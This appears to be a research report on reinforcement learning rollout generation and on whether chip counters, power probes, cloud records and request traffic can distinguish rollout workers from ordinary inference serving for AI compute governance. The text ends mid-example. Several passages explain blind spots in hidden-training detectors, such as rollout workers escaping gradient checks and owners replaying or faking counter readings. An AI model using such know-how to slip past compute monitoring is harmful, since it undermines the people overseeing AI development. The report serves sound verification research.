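# Telling reinforcement learning rollout generation apart from ordinary inference serving

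## How reinforcement learning generates its own training data, and who could watch it happen

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model tries a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge existing collection. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own training data during the run. It does so through inference, the same computation a company performs when it runs a finished model to answer customers' requests (inference serving).

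A large part of a training run can happen on machines that never update the model. Those machines can be in another country or belong to a different company. Laws and proposed agreements on AI often treat training a model differently from running one, so it matters in practice whether an outsider could tell these machines from ones that serve customers.

### One turn of the cycle

A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for scoring and learning. The policy is the current version of the model being trained. Rollout workers are the machines that run the policy to generate rollouts, and the trainer is the group of machines that uses scored rollouts to update the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

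A cycle starts with prompts, which in a coding task might each describe a bug. The policy then reads files, edits code and runs commands inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment created for that one rollout. The sandbox then runs tests, and the share that pass becomes the score. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes this arrangement for open-source training systems, where workers usually generate 8 or 16 rollouts from the same prompt, and as many as 64 for hard tasks such as writing low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing).

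The reason for this group sampling is that a score means little alone. In the most common open method, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each rollout's score counts only relative to its group. For G rollouts with scores r_1 to r_G, the "advantage" of rollout i is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If two of eight rollouts pass, scoring 1, and six fail, scoring 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. (Many implementations also divide by the spread of the scores.) The trainer makes the successful rollouts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

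The trainer then sends the new weights to the workers, and the next prompts go out.

What happens on the chips differs between these steps. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chip runs the text so far through the model's layers and arrives at a probability for each possible next token. Serving a customer needs nothing more than forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient: for every weight, how much a small change to it would improve or worsen the result. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights. All this takes memory. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLinf*, note that training needs substantially more of it than inference does, because the chips must hold gradients and the optimizer's own records. (The widely used Adam optimizer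 keeps two running averages for every weight.)

Generation has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces tokens one at a time, and each step has to fetch weights from memory to add a single token to each rollout. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode, and much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

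The chip stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already handled in a KV cache, named after the "keys" and "values" it contains, to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every token. The cache grows as the rollout grows, and the memory left over after loading the weights limits how many rollouts a worker can run at once. The cached results are also specific to the version of the policy that computed them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which workers recompute the cache every time new weights arrive.

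Prefill, decode and the KV cache work the same way in rollout generation as when a chatbot answers a customer. The software is often the same too. Mellum2's workers ran vLLM, an open-source program that companies also use for ordinary serving.

### Why the workers moved away from the trainer

Many systems have used the same GPUs for generation and training, alternating between the two. *OrchestrRL* (2026) makes the basic objection that generation relies heavily on memory bandwidth and training on arithmetic, so shared hardware suits neither very well. Uneven rollout lengths make the problem worse. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 64 H100 GPUs, the share of unfinished responses soon fell below 5%, but the whole run then had to wait for those few. Many GPUs sat idle in the meantime, and adding more would only have increased the number idle.

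Giving each job its own machines lets an operator size and equip them separately. But the two groups still wait for each other if the workers need the latest weights before they start and the trainer needs all the rollouts before it starts. Asynchronous training drops that requirement, so the workers keep generating rollouts with the weights they have while the trainer prepares the next version.

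The drawback is policy lag, the number of weight updates between the version that generated a rollout and the version trained on it. Some systems swap in new weights during a rollout, so an older policy generates the beginning and a newer one generates the end. Some lag is tolerable, but too much harms learning, so operators set a cap. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) capped lag at four updates for its computer-use model. The full run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes, so a rollout could be roughly half an hour behind and still be used for training.

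| Run | GPUs in the trainer | GPUs generating rollouts | Cap on policy lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *OrchestrRL*, 14-billion-parameter model | 32 | 40 | 1 update |
| *Qwen-CUA*, 397-billion-parameter model | 256 | 256 | 4 updates |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | 64 | 192 | 16 updates |
| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 16 updates |

The workers in the Qwen3 run had three times as many GPUs as the trainer but still couldn't keep up, and the trainer spent 30% of its time waiting. In the GLM-5 run, the trainer waited 74% of the time. Some runs give the trainer more GPUs than the workers. One in the same article had 48 GPUs for the trainer and 24 for the workers, but its trainer was also idle 30% to 60% of the time, so generation was the bottleneck in all three runs.

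Once training and rollout generation run on separate machines, those machines can be far apart. The machines inside a trainer have to exchange large volumes of intermediate results at every step, so they need a very fast shared network. Rollout workers don't exchange anything with one another. Each worker needs the current weights, some prompts and a connection to its sandboxes, and it sends back little data. The weights are the largest transfer, which *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 16 gigabytes per worker per update for a model with 8 billion parameters.

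Ruan and colleagues give three reasons why developers scatter workers anyway. First, a single region may not have enough machines. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, trained across three regions for GPUs and four more for ordinary processors. Second, a scattered run can survive an outage at one site. Third, it can be cheaper. They priced 16 GPUs from two providers at $26 to $27 an hour, rentable by the hour, against $32 to $38 for a tightly connected cluster that had to be rented for at least a day to a week. Their own system, with workers in up to four regions on three continents and a policy lag of one update, came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. They tested it on small models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, so Composer 2 is better evidence that the approach works at industrial scale.

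*ECHO-2* (2026) also moves rollouts off data-centre clusters onto cheaper distributed machines, and lets the user choose how much lag to permit. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) took rollouts from contributors' machines across the internet. Scoring can also run separately. Mellum2's checkers were separate services that the workers' side reached by ordinary web requests, and they could run on their own cluster.

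### How much of the computing this is

Rollouts were a minor part of most accounts of AI computing in early 2025. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made this kind of training famous, used 0.14 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% as much as the 2.66 million used for pretraining. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares this with two recent models. Beam, from the American company Reflection AI, used about 7.1 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and fewer than 4.1 million for pretraining, a ratio above 1.7. The ratio for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is about 4, though Lambert estimated the number of GPUs used in pretraining.

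Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous run on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs that completed over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, an average of more than 40 per second. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the company counted about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, and that the fleet running them peaked at 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

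Only estimates are available for the largest developers. Lambert reproduces one from the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of their computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and post-training covers more than rollouts, but the direction of the shift agrees with what the open developers have published.

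GPU-hours somewhat overstate how much computation reinforcement learning does, as Lambert points out, because chips spend so much of the time decoding with their arithmetic units half idle. A standard rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two operations per active weight for each token and a backward pass about four, so generating a token takes two and training on it takes six. If the trainer used every token once, the workers would do about a quarter of the arithmetic, while in the Qwen3 run above they held three quarters of the GPUs. Discarded rollouts raise the workers' share of the arithmetic because they are generated but never trained on.

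### Who could be watching

The cloud provider that rents out the machines has the broadest view. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers already collect. They know who holds the account, which machines the customer rents and for how many hours, and a customer can hardly falsify the machine types and hours, because the bill depends on them. Providers also measure power consumption and traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. They meter data going in and out, so they can know how much moved, when, and to which endpoint. By design, they don't normally look at the customer's code or data, so they know very little about a job's purpose.

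Workload classification means working out the kind of job from such outside signals. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out by using tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilization, with characteristic patterns of communication between machines and little traffic with the outside world. These traits describe pretraining in 2024 well, but a rented group of rollout workers may have none of them. It can be small, its load rises and falls as rollouts finish, its machines barely communicate with each other, and it has to keep fetching weights from somewhere else. Heim and colleagues put reinforcement learning under "enhancement", a stage that refines a trained model on a smaller data set. They thought scale would help tell the stages apart, but it is a much weaker guide after Beam.

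Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates provider records as usable today but notes that each provider holds only its own, and that nobody's records cover machines a developer owns. If a run rents workers from four companies, each company has records of only part of the run.

A network observer, such as an internet carrier or an agency with access to a data centre's external links, sees less detail but may see traffic from several providers. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, so the observer sees only the size, timing and two endpoints of each flow. It cannot see traffic that stays inside a building.

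Sensors on or near the chip offer the closest but narrowest view. Chips report telemetry such as power draw, temperature, memory use and utilization. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links, as Ansari notes, although Nvidia designed them for debugging. These readings describe the computation in detail but don't show what happens to the generated text afterwards.

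### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A chip that is computing gradients runs a backward pass, stores gradients and optimizer state in its memory, and exchanges data with the other chips in the trainer. Someone with good enough instruments might therefore be able to detect this by examining that one chip while it runs.

A rollout worker generates text that will be used for training, but it computes no gradients itself. The chip would run the same prefill and decode if the text were going to a customer. Whether anyone trains on the text depends on what other people do with it later, on other machines. Any evidence of training use therefore has to come from which prompts arrive, how often the weights change, and where the text goes.

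(Strictly, even "yes" is too simple for a rollout worker. The Qwen3 run started more rollouts than it needed and threw away 60% of them, unfinished or faulty, and no trainer ever used those. The question makes more sense for a machine's output over days than for any single rollout.)

If a rule restricts training but permits inference, an inspector who only needs to know whether a training run exists can look for the trainer, since some machine has to compute gradients. Other aims require knowing which machines are used for training, including those that compute no gradients. Suppose a rule allowed training on no more than 64 GPUs and left inference unrestricted. An inspector who looked for gradients in the Qwen3 run would find 64 GPUs and pass it, though 256 were at work on the same model. Proposals for an interconnect limit, which would cap the data rate between groups of chips, are meant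 to stop large-scale training and leave inference alone. They face a similar problem because rollout workers can manage with slow links. In a country that hosted only the rollout workers, an inspector would find no gradients, however large the run.

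## What chip counters and power measurements show

Several detectors use a chip's counters or its power supply to determine whether it is training a model. They perform well on the examples their builders tried, but they depend on the physical effects of computing gradients, which rollout workers do not do.

### What gradients look like from outside

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, a typical layer multiplies a table of numbers X, which represents the text, by the layer's weights W:

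Y = XW

The backward pass starts from a table G, which records how the training error would change with each entry of Y. The chip then computes G Wᵀ, which it passes back to the preceding layer, and Xᵀ G, which is the gradient for this layer's weights. Each product takes about as much work as XW did, so a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second and found that a forward pass produced a short stretch of high power, while the backward pass was longer and more variable.

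After the backward pass comes the optimizer update. For each weight, the chip reads the gradient and the optimizer's running averages, does a few operations and writes the results back. Most of that time goes on moving data, so the arithmetic units go quiet and power drops for a moment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update made training stand out more than anything else did. They measure the dip as

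depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording)

where both figures describe the strength of the current signal. The depth stays near zero during forward and backward passes, and an update generally raises it.

The power use of a large training run also rises and falls regularly, because the trainer's chips repeat the same steps together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients. In the paper's simulations, a meter on the building's supply that took at least two readings a second could detect 96% or more of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

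A rollout worker should leave none of these marks.

### Three detectors and the examples behind them

In the largest study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine GPU counters that data centres can already collect through Nvidia's management software. The counters measure chip utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over the link to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari read them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200.

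Their detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The version they propose to deploy first separates machine learning from other work, then training from inference. The second step excludes absolute levels such as average power and relies on how the readings vary and repeat over time. They tested the detector on 30-second stretches from runs kept out of the fitting data. It classified 98.2% of them correctly, missed about 1% of the training, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, which would mean many false alarms across a fleet of thousands of chips.

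Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and sampling it ten million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings last five seconds each and cover 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A random forest classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

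For each model, the inference and training recordings differ only in the task. This makes the comparison a clean test of gradient computation, but to match the recordings so closely, Gargiulo and Kulp had to use a narrow kind of inference. The chip only ran forward passes over complete texts, as in prefill, so their "inference" class lacks token-by-token decoding, which takes up most of the time in both chatbot servers and rollout workers.

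Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a detector only to permitted work, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. The operator declares what a chip will run, someone records the chip's current while it does so, and the detector later raises an alarm at anything that doesn't resemble the recording. Kimpson also used a Rogowski coil, and recorded 23.4 hours of GPU current during idling, training and inference. With inference and idling as the permitted work, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

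The accuracy of this kind of detector depends on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which any inspector would notice. A contaminated recording is more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training and also raise no false alarms the rest of the time.

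Deliberate disguise lowered detection in some of the tests in these studies, in the hardest cases to below half.

| Study | Instrument | Examples of training | Examples of inference | Reinforcement learning rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, read once a second | 867 runs, 421 of them disguised | 352 runs, 264 of them with language models | None |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 510 ordinary recordings, plus 680 disguised | 170 recordings, with no decode | None |
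| Kimpson | Current probe on a GPU | Used for testing only | Inference, with idling also permitted | None listed |

None of the three studies lists a rollout worker among its examples, and no later published test seems to include one. Ordinary serving is also poorly covered. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once, the usual work of most commercial inference machines, among the gaps in their data.

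### Arithmetic intensity

A simpler test, with no fitted detector, might flag a chip as suspicious if its arithmetic intensity is in the usual range for training. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Work with a lower intensity has to wait for memory, while work with a higher intensity keeps the arithmetic units busy. Training has a high intensity because each weight fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens.

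Rahman and Tajdari tried this with 286 configurations on an H100, none of which was training. The rule would have flagged 101 of them, or 35%. Image models entered training's range when they processed large batches, and language-model prefill matched training almost exactly. Decode stayed well away from it, because the chip kept having to fetch the KV cache. (They tested only 30 decode configurations, all with models of the GPT-2 family, which are tiny by current standards.)

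So the rule would flag innocent prefill machines, and would pass a worker that spends its time decoding. Could a worker with a very large batch still end up in training's range? Suppose it generates B rollouts at once. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per rollout, so

intensity ≈ 2B / 2 = B operations per byte

*The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) gives the same rule, that arithmetic intensity roughly equals batch size if KV cache traffic is ignored. Intensity is about 1 for a single chat and about 256 for a batch of 256 rollouts, which is close to the point where an H100's arithmetic units are fully used.

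Real workers are likely to fall well short of this. Each rollout has its own KV cache, so the chip can't share one fetch across the batch, and long rollouts have large caches. Many current models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. If each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, a batch of 256 gives each expert only 16 tokens on average, and B in the formula falls to 16. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* reports one serving measurement in which a group of chips that only decoded kept their matrix-multiplication units busy 2.9% of the time.

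A large batch would be weak evidence of rollout generation, because companies that serve customers also want large batches. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256, the energy used per output token fell by a factor of 17 to 72.

### What the detectors would probably make of a rollout worker

There is no direct test to go on, so everything in the next few paragraphs is a prediction inferred from how the detectors work and what their builders fitted them to.

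Rahman and Tajdari's detector would most likely label a rollout worker "inference", because a steadily decoding chip lacks the repeating pattern of training steps. The detector also works fairly well on unfamiliar jobs. When they left one ordinary workload at a time out of the fitting data, accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. But a busy worker runs dozens or hundreds of rollouts at once, and nothing in the data closely resembles that. The method can also fail badly on unfamiliar readings. After they fitted it to a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often dropped below 50%.

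Even a "training" label for rollout generation wouldn't help an inspector much. If this detector classified heavy parallel decoding as training, it would presumably flag busy chatbot servers too, and the inspector still couldn't tell the two apart.

The output of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector is harder to predict because its examples don't include decode. "Inference" again seems the most likely label, since the worker's power has no optimizer dip. "Non-AI" is also possible, because decode mostly moves data through memory, as do several of their non-AI jobs. A false "training" label is a risk too. Memory bandwidth limits both decode and the optimizer update, so a recording of mostly prefill with a brief stretch of decode might contain something like an optimizer dip. Customers' requests could produce the same pattern.

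Kimpson's detector would probably raise no alarm if the reference recording used the same model and software as the rollout worker, because the worker does almost nothing but inference and idling, and both are permitted. It still has the best chance of the three detectors of detecting something odd, because it responds to any unfamiliar activity. An unusual batch size or a sudden load of new weights might trigger it. But a new customer with unusual requests could trigger it too, since an alarm only means that the chip did something outside the recording. Rollout generation is also a form of inference, so an operator could honestly include it in the declared work, and then it would raise no alarm.

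The building-level method of Kimpson and colleagues looks for power cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3 seconds. Modern serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step, which they expect to spread the power signal over many frequencies. The same should hold for rollout workers that run the same software. However, they built the inference part of their simulation themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. They also warn that bulk inference jobs, such as large evaluations, may have a cycle that looks like training. Rollout generation is also a bulk job, so the detector might flag a hall full of rollout workers but be unable to distinguish it from one running evaluations.

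### Power figures from reinforcement learning runs

Some power figures from actual runs exist, and they go against the usual expectation. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the energy that went into Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They give the average power of the H100 GPUs at each stage:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
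| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 620–649 W |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 560–660 W |
| Reinforcement learning: rollout workers | about 600 W |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 130–220 W |

The trainer's GPUs had such low average power because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for rollouts. An inspector who treated high average power as a sign of training would flag the rollout workers, which compute no gradients, and dismiss the trainer as nearly idle.

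Total energy is lopsided in the same direction. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, rollout generation used about 85,800 kilowatt-hours and the trainer about 12,100, a ratio of seven to one. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is hard for a developer to disguise, because training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much as running a forward pass over them. That is true of text that already exists. Writing new text one token at a time is much less efficient, so in reinforcement learning most of the energy can go to the machines that only run inference. (Their proposed detector ignores absolute power when it separates training from inference, so this reversal need not break it.)

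The 600 W figure is less certain than the others. Morrison and colleagues call it an estimate, and they seem to have used it for every model, since their energy totals for rollout generation all work out to 600 W per GPU. They also call the rollout side "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". That fits the predictions above, but it describes the software rather than reporting a test result.

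*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), by engineers at Nvidia, reports average power for each phase of a run on 32 H100s, including generation, training and the transfer of new weights. Detectors need continuous measurements, because they rely on how power changes from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues' collection contains continuous power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, but it lists none from reinforcement learning. There seems to be no public power trace of a rollout worker on which to test the existing detectors.

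### Fainter traces

Rollout workers do a few things that ordinary servers do rarely, and fine enough readings might pick some of them up.

The most distinctive sign of rollout generation is probably the arrival of new weights. Some asynchronous workers finish their current rollouts before loading the weights, as Sharma and colleagues describe. Others load them partway through and then have to recompute the KV cache of every unfinished rollout.

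Loading can be too quick to see. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, and a GPU can copy that from its host computer's memory in well under a second, so counters read once a second might barely register it. Recomputing the caches should be much easier to spot. Suppose this worker has 60 unfinished rollouts that average 5,000 tokens. That makes 300,000 tokens, and at two operations per weight for each token,

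300,000 × 16 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

An H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second would need about 12 seconds of intense, prefill-like work right after a pause, and would repeat this after every update. A customer who submits several long documents can cause a similar burst, so the repetition would be the distinguishing sign. The Qwen-CUA run averaged one update every seven minutes. Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector on stretches of at most two minutes, which could include one burst but not the previous one, about seven minutes earlier.

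Uneven rollout lengths also leave a trace, because a chip has fewer and fewer rollouts to run as a batch nears its end. *CTRL* (2026) reports that a reasoning model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens had a median response of 8,519 tokens, and that 19.1% of responses reached the limit. Half of such a batch would finish by a little past the midpoint, and about a fifth would run to the limit and stop almost together. In a 20-step run on eight H200s, *TIDE* (2026) found that both batch size and decoding speed declined as each GPU neared the end of its work. GPUs that finished early then sat idle, wasting up to 30% of GPU-hours.

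The "GPU utilization" counter doesn't show this decline well, because it records the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all, and a single unfinished rollout is enough to keep it high. Power draw or the activity of the matrix units would show the decline more clearly. Clock speed doesn't help by default, because Nvidia's power management keeps even waiting GPUs near their top speed. Sharma and colleagues' software lowers the clock speed of waiting GPUs from about 1,980 to 345 megahertz, so if operators adopt it to save electricity, anyone who can read the clock counter will easily see the waiting. The software would also change the trainer's power pattern, so detectors fitted to older runs might need refitting even though nobody had tried to fool them.

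The sag is clearest in runs where workers wait for the trainer, and operators have good reason to eliminate it. Asynchronous systems can start a new rollout whenever an old one finishes. Sharma and colleagues tried lower clock speeds for both the workers and the trainer in four asynchronous runs. In each run, their software ended up slowing only the trainer, because slowing the workers never saved enough energy to justify the lost speed. That suggests the workers had little slack. The busier a system keeps its workers, the more their power draw should resemble that of a steadily loaded server.

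Wang and colleagues found a regular power pulse in some inference too. It appeared when they kept a fixed number of requests running and made all the outputs the same length, so that requests finished together and new ones started together. A rollout worker may also keep a fixed number of rollouts running, but their lengths vary so much that they would soon stop finishing together, and the pulse would probably fade.

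Alternation between generation and training is a stronger sign, but it only occurs when the same machine does both. Existing detectors could pick up the gradient computation on such a machine, but only if they take measurements while it is training. In the Olmo 3 runs, generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it. At a similar ratio, a shared machine would spend roughly a ninth of its time training, so a single 30-second spot check would usually land on generation. Continuous monitoring would avoid this problem. *CTRL* describes a system that runs both jobs on the same GPUs at the same time, so the phases don't alternate, though the GPUs still compute gradients.

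Large runs are more likely to keep rollout generation and training on separate machines. In Beam's reinforcement learning run, inference used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for every GPU used for training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A perfect detector of gradient computation would therefore have missed about 80% to 84% of the roughly 10,500 GPUs. Identifying the type of hardware wouldn't have helped either, since Reflection used the same standard Nvidia racks for training and for its core inference capacity.

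A synchronous run could also show up at the building's meter as a slow rise and fall in power once per update. Kimpson and colleagues' detector isn't designed to find this pattern. It examines five minutes of data at a time, which is less than one cycle at Qwen-CUA's pace. Detecting slower cycles would take hours of data, but it doesn't look technically hard.

All of these traces are better evidence of batch work than of training. A company that evaluates a model on thousands of questions also starts many jobs together and waits for the slowest, and one that compares successive versions of a model repeatedly loads new weights. To test how well the traces identify training, someone would have to run the same model on the same chips in at least three ways: with replayed customer traffic, with a bulk evaluation, and with rollouts that include regular weight updates. This would not take much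 compute, since Gargiulo and Kulp needed only one GPU and all of Rahman and Tajdari's runs together took about 117 GPU-hours.

### Who controls the readings

Counter readings are only useful if they are genuine, and whether they can be trusted depends on who controls the machine. A customer who rents GPUs usually controls the programs but not the underlying system, so the cloud provider can read the counters itself and has fairly good reason to believe them. A company that owns its machines controls both, and a better classifier would not make its readings more trustworthy. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the company's software could report values that nobody measured, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a different one.

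For a regulator to rely on counters in that case, Rahman and Tajdari write, the chip has to deliver its readings by a route that the owner can't alter. It also has to sign them, with protection against replaying old ones, so that nobody can swap them on the way to the inspector. The monitoring program has to prove that it is the approved version, since an owner could otherwise install one that labels everything inference. These requirements are part of a wider set of proposals for building verification into AI chips, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines. In a funding request on Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, Rahman plans further tests with separate sensors, because weaknesses in Nvidia's software or the operating system could let someone insert false readings.

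An inspector's own probe or meter does not rely on the owner's software, so it can also be used to check the counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an inexpensive smart plug and found that, for undisguised work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported. False power readings would have to match such a meter to go unnoticed. The drawback is that someone needs access to install the probe, protect it and probably keep watching it on site. For a detector like Kimpson's, someone also has to make sure the reference recording contains only what the operator declared.

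These protections matter most for the trainer, because accurate readings would reveal that it is training. The owner of a rollout worker has much less reason to tamper, since accurate counters would show a chip running inference.

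## How the stream of requests differs from customer traffic

A rollout worker runs the same computation as a chatbot server, but its requests come from a training program. That program controls when it sends them, how many copies of each prompt it sends and how long it waits for the answers. In ordinary serving, thousands of people and applications make those choices separately. An observer who can see the requests therefore has evidence that chip-level classifiers lack.

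### What customers send

Several companies have released records of real traffic. An early one, *BurstGPT* (2024), covers 5.29 million requests from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.48 billion requests on a commercial marketplace with users around the world.

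Alibaba's traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning, with an especially steep drop for code completion. It was often bursty from one second to the next as well. A common measure of this is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests:

CV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap)

Requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate have a CV of 1. Much of Alibaba's general-purpose traffic had a CV above 1, which Xiang and colleagues suspect was partly due to programs submitting requests in batches. Role-playing chat, where a person types each message, wasn't bursty at all on the day they studied. Traffic to reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, mostly had a CV near or below 1.

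The daily cycle is a less reliable sign of customers than it might seem. Zhang and colleagues found no pronounced daily cycle in the marketplace's volume, because its users live in so many time zones. Customers aren't always numerous, either. One small Alibaba model had 2,412 clients, and 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. (A client can be a whole application with many users behind it.)

Most customers get short answers. On the marketplace, most outputs were under about 300 tokens whatever the task, while prompts varied widely. Reasoning models write much more. In conversations with DeepSeek's R1 on Alibaba's service, the gap between messages was typically around 100 seconds, about what one would expect from a person reading and typing.

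Customers also expect a prompt reply, so providers set response-time targets, such as a limit on the delay before the first token. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that delaying a customer's request makes the service visibly slower, whereas a trainer can delay a rollout, move it to another machine, cut it short or sometimes drop it.

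### What a trainer sends

Synchronous training produces the most distinctive traffic, because the trainer starts whole groups of rollouts together and then waits for all of them to finish. The trainer also draws on a limited set of tasks, so prompts repeat on later passes through the data.

NVIDIA (2026) similarly describes a workload in which many attempts begin with identical text and the slowest required rollout can delay the next training step. NVIDIA's documentation page *Reinforcement Learning* adds that the traffic arrives in bursts. NVIDIA is describing problems that its own serving software, Dynamo, is meant to solve, but developers' measurements largely agree with its description.

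*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed production figures. They trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Alibaba's coding product Qoder on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five GPUs generating rollouts for each one in the trainer. Prompts reached 12,000 tokens and responses 46,000. Tasks averaged from 1 to 48 turns, or exchanges between the model and its sandbox. In every training step the longest response was more than five times the average length, and in the worst step it was nine times.

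Hong, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality*, recorded a stream that mixed three kinds of rollout, using a system built with the Chinese developer StepFun:

| Kind of rollout | Requests | Median input (tokens) | Median output (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents using tools over many turns | 73,659 | 37,757 | 148 |
| Responses scored for human preference | 599 | 60 | 7,344 |
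| Problems with checkable answers | 809 | 156 | 47,583 |

Output length would easily distinguish the problems with checkable answers from customer traffic. Their median output is over 45,000 tokens, and at least one in twenty came close to the system's limit of 128,000. Most marketplace outputs are no longer than 300 tokens. But agents sent 98% of the requests, and their median output length would be ordinary on any service for customers. Each agent session made about 70 requests, and each request typically sent a long history and got back a short command, much as requests from a customer's coding agent do.

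Even rollouts from the same prompt finish at very different times. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) found that the lengths of such rollouts differed by a factor of about ten. *Heddle* (2026) profiled agent rollouts and found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median.

Agents also have to wait for their tools. In a smaller test by Gao and colleagues, where an 8-billion-parameter model fixed software bugs, a training step took 366 seconds on average. Generating text took only 54% of that time, and starting the sandboxes took another 15%. When sandboxes failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds. In the mixed stream, tools and their coordination took up 6.6% of an agent task's time with one model and 22.7% with another. In *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), some tasks on a simulated desktop lasted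 more than 40 minutes. Someone monitoring the GPU may not notice these waits, because a worker can generate text for other rollouts in the meantime.

### A worked example with 1,024 requests

Suppose a trainer releases 64 prompts and asks for 16 rollouts of each, 1,024 in total, while a public service receives 1,024 requests from separate customers. To isolate the effect of how the requests arrive, suppose both groups have 1,000-token prompts and outputs that average 10,000 tokens, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution. Xiang and colleagues found that this distribution fits most ordinary customer traffic well. At 50 tokens a second, an average request takes 200 seconds.

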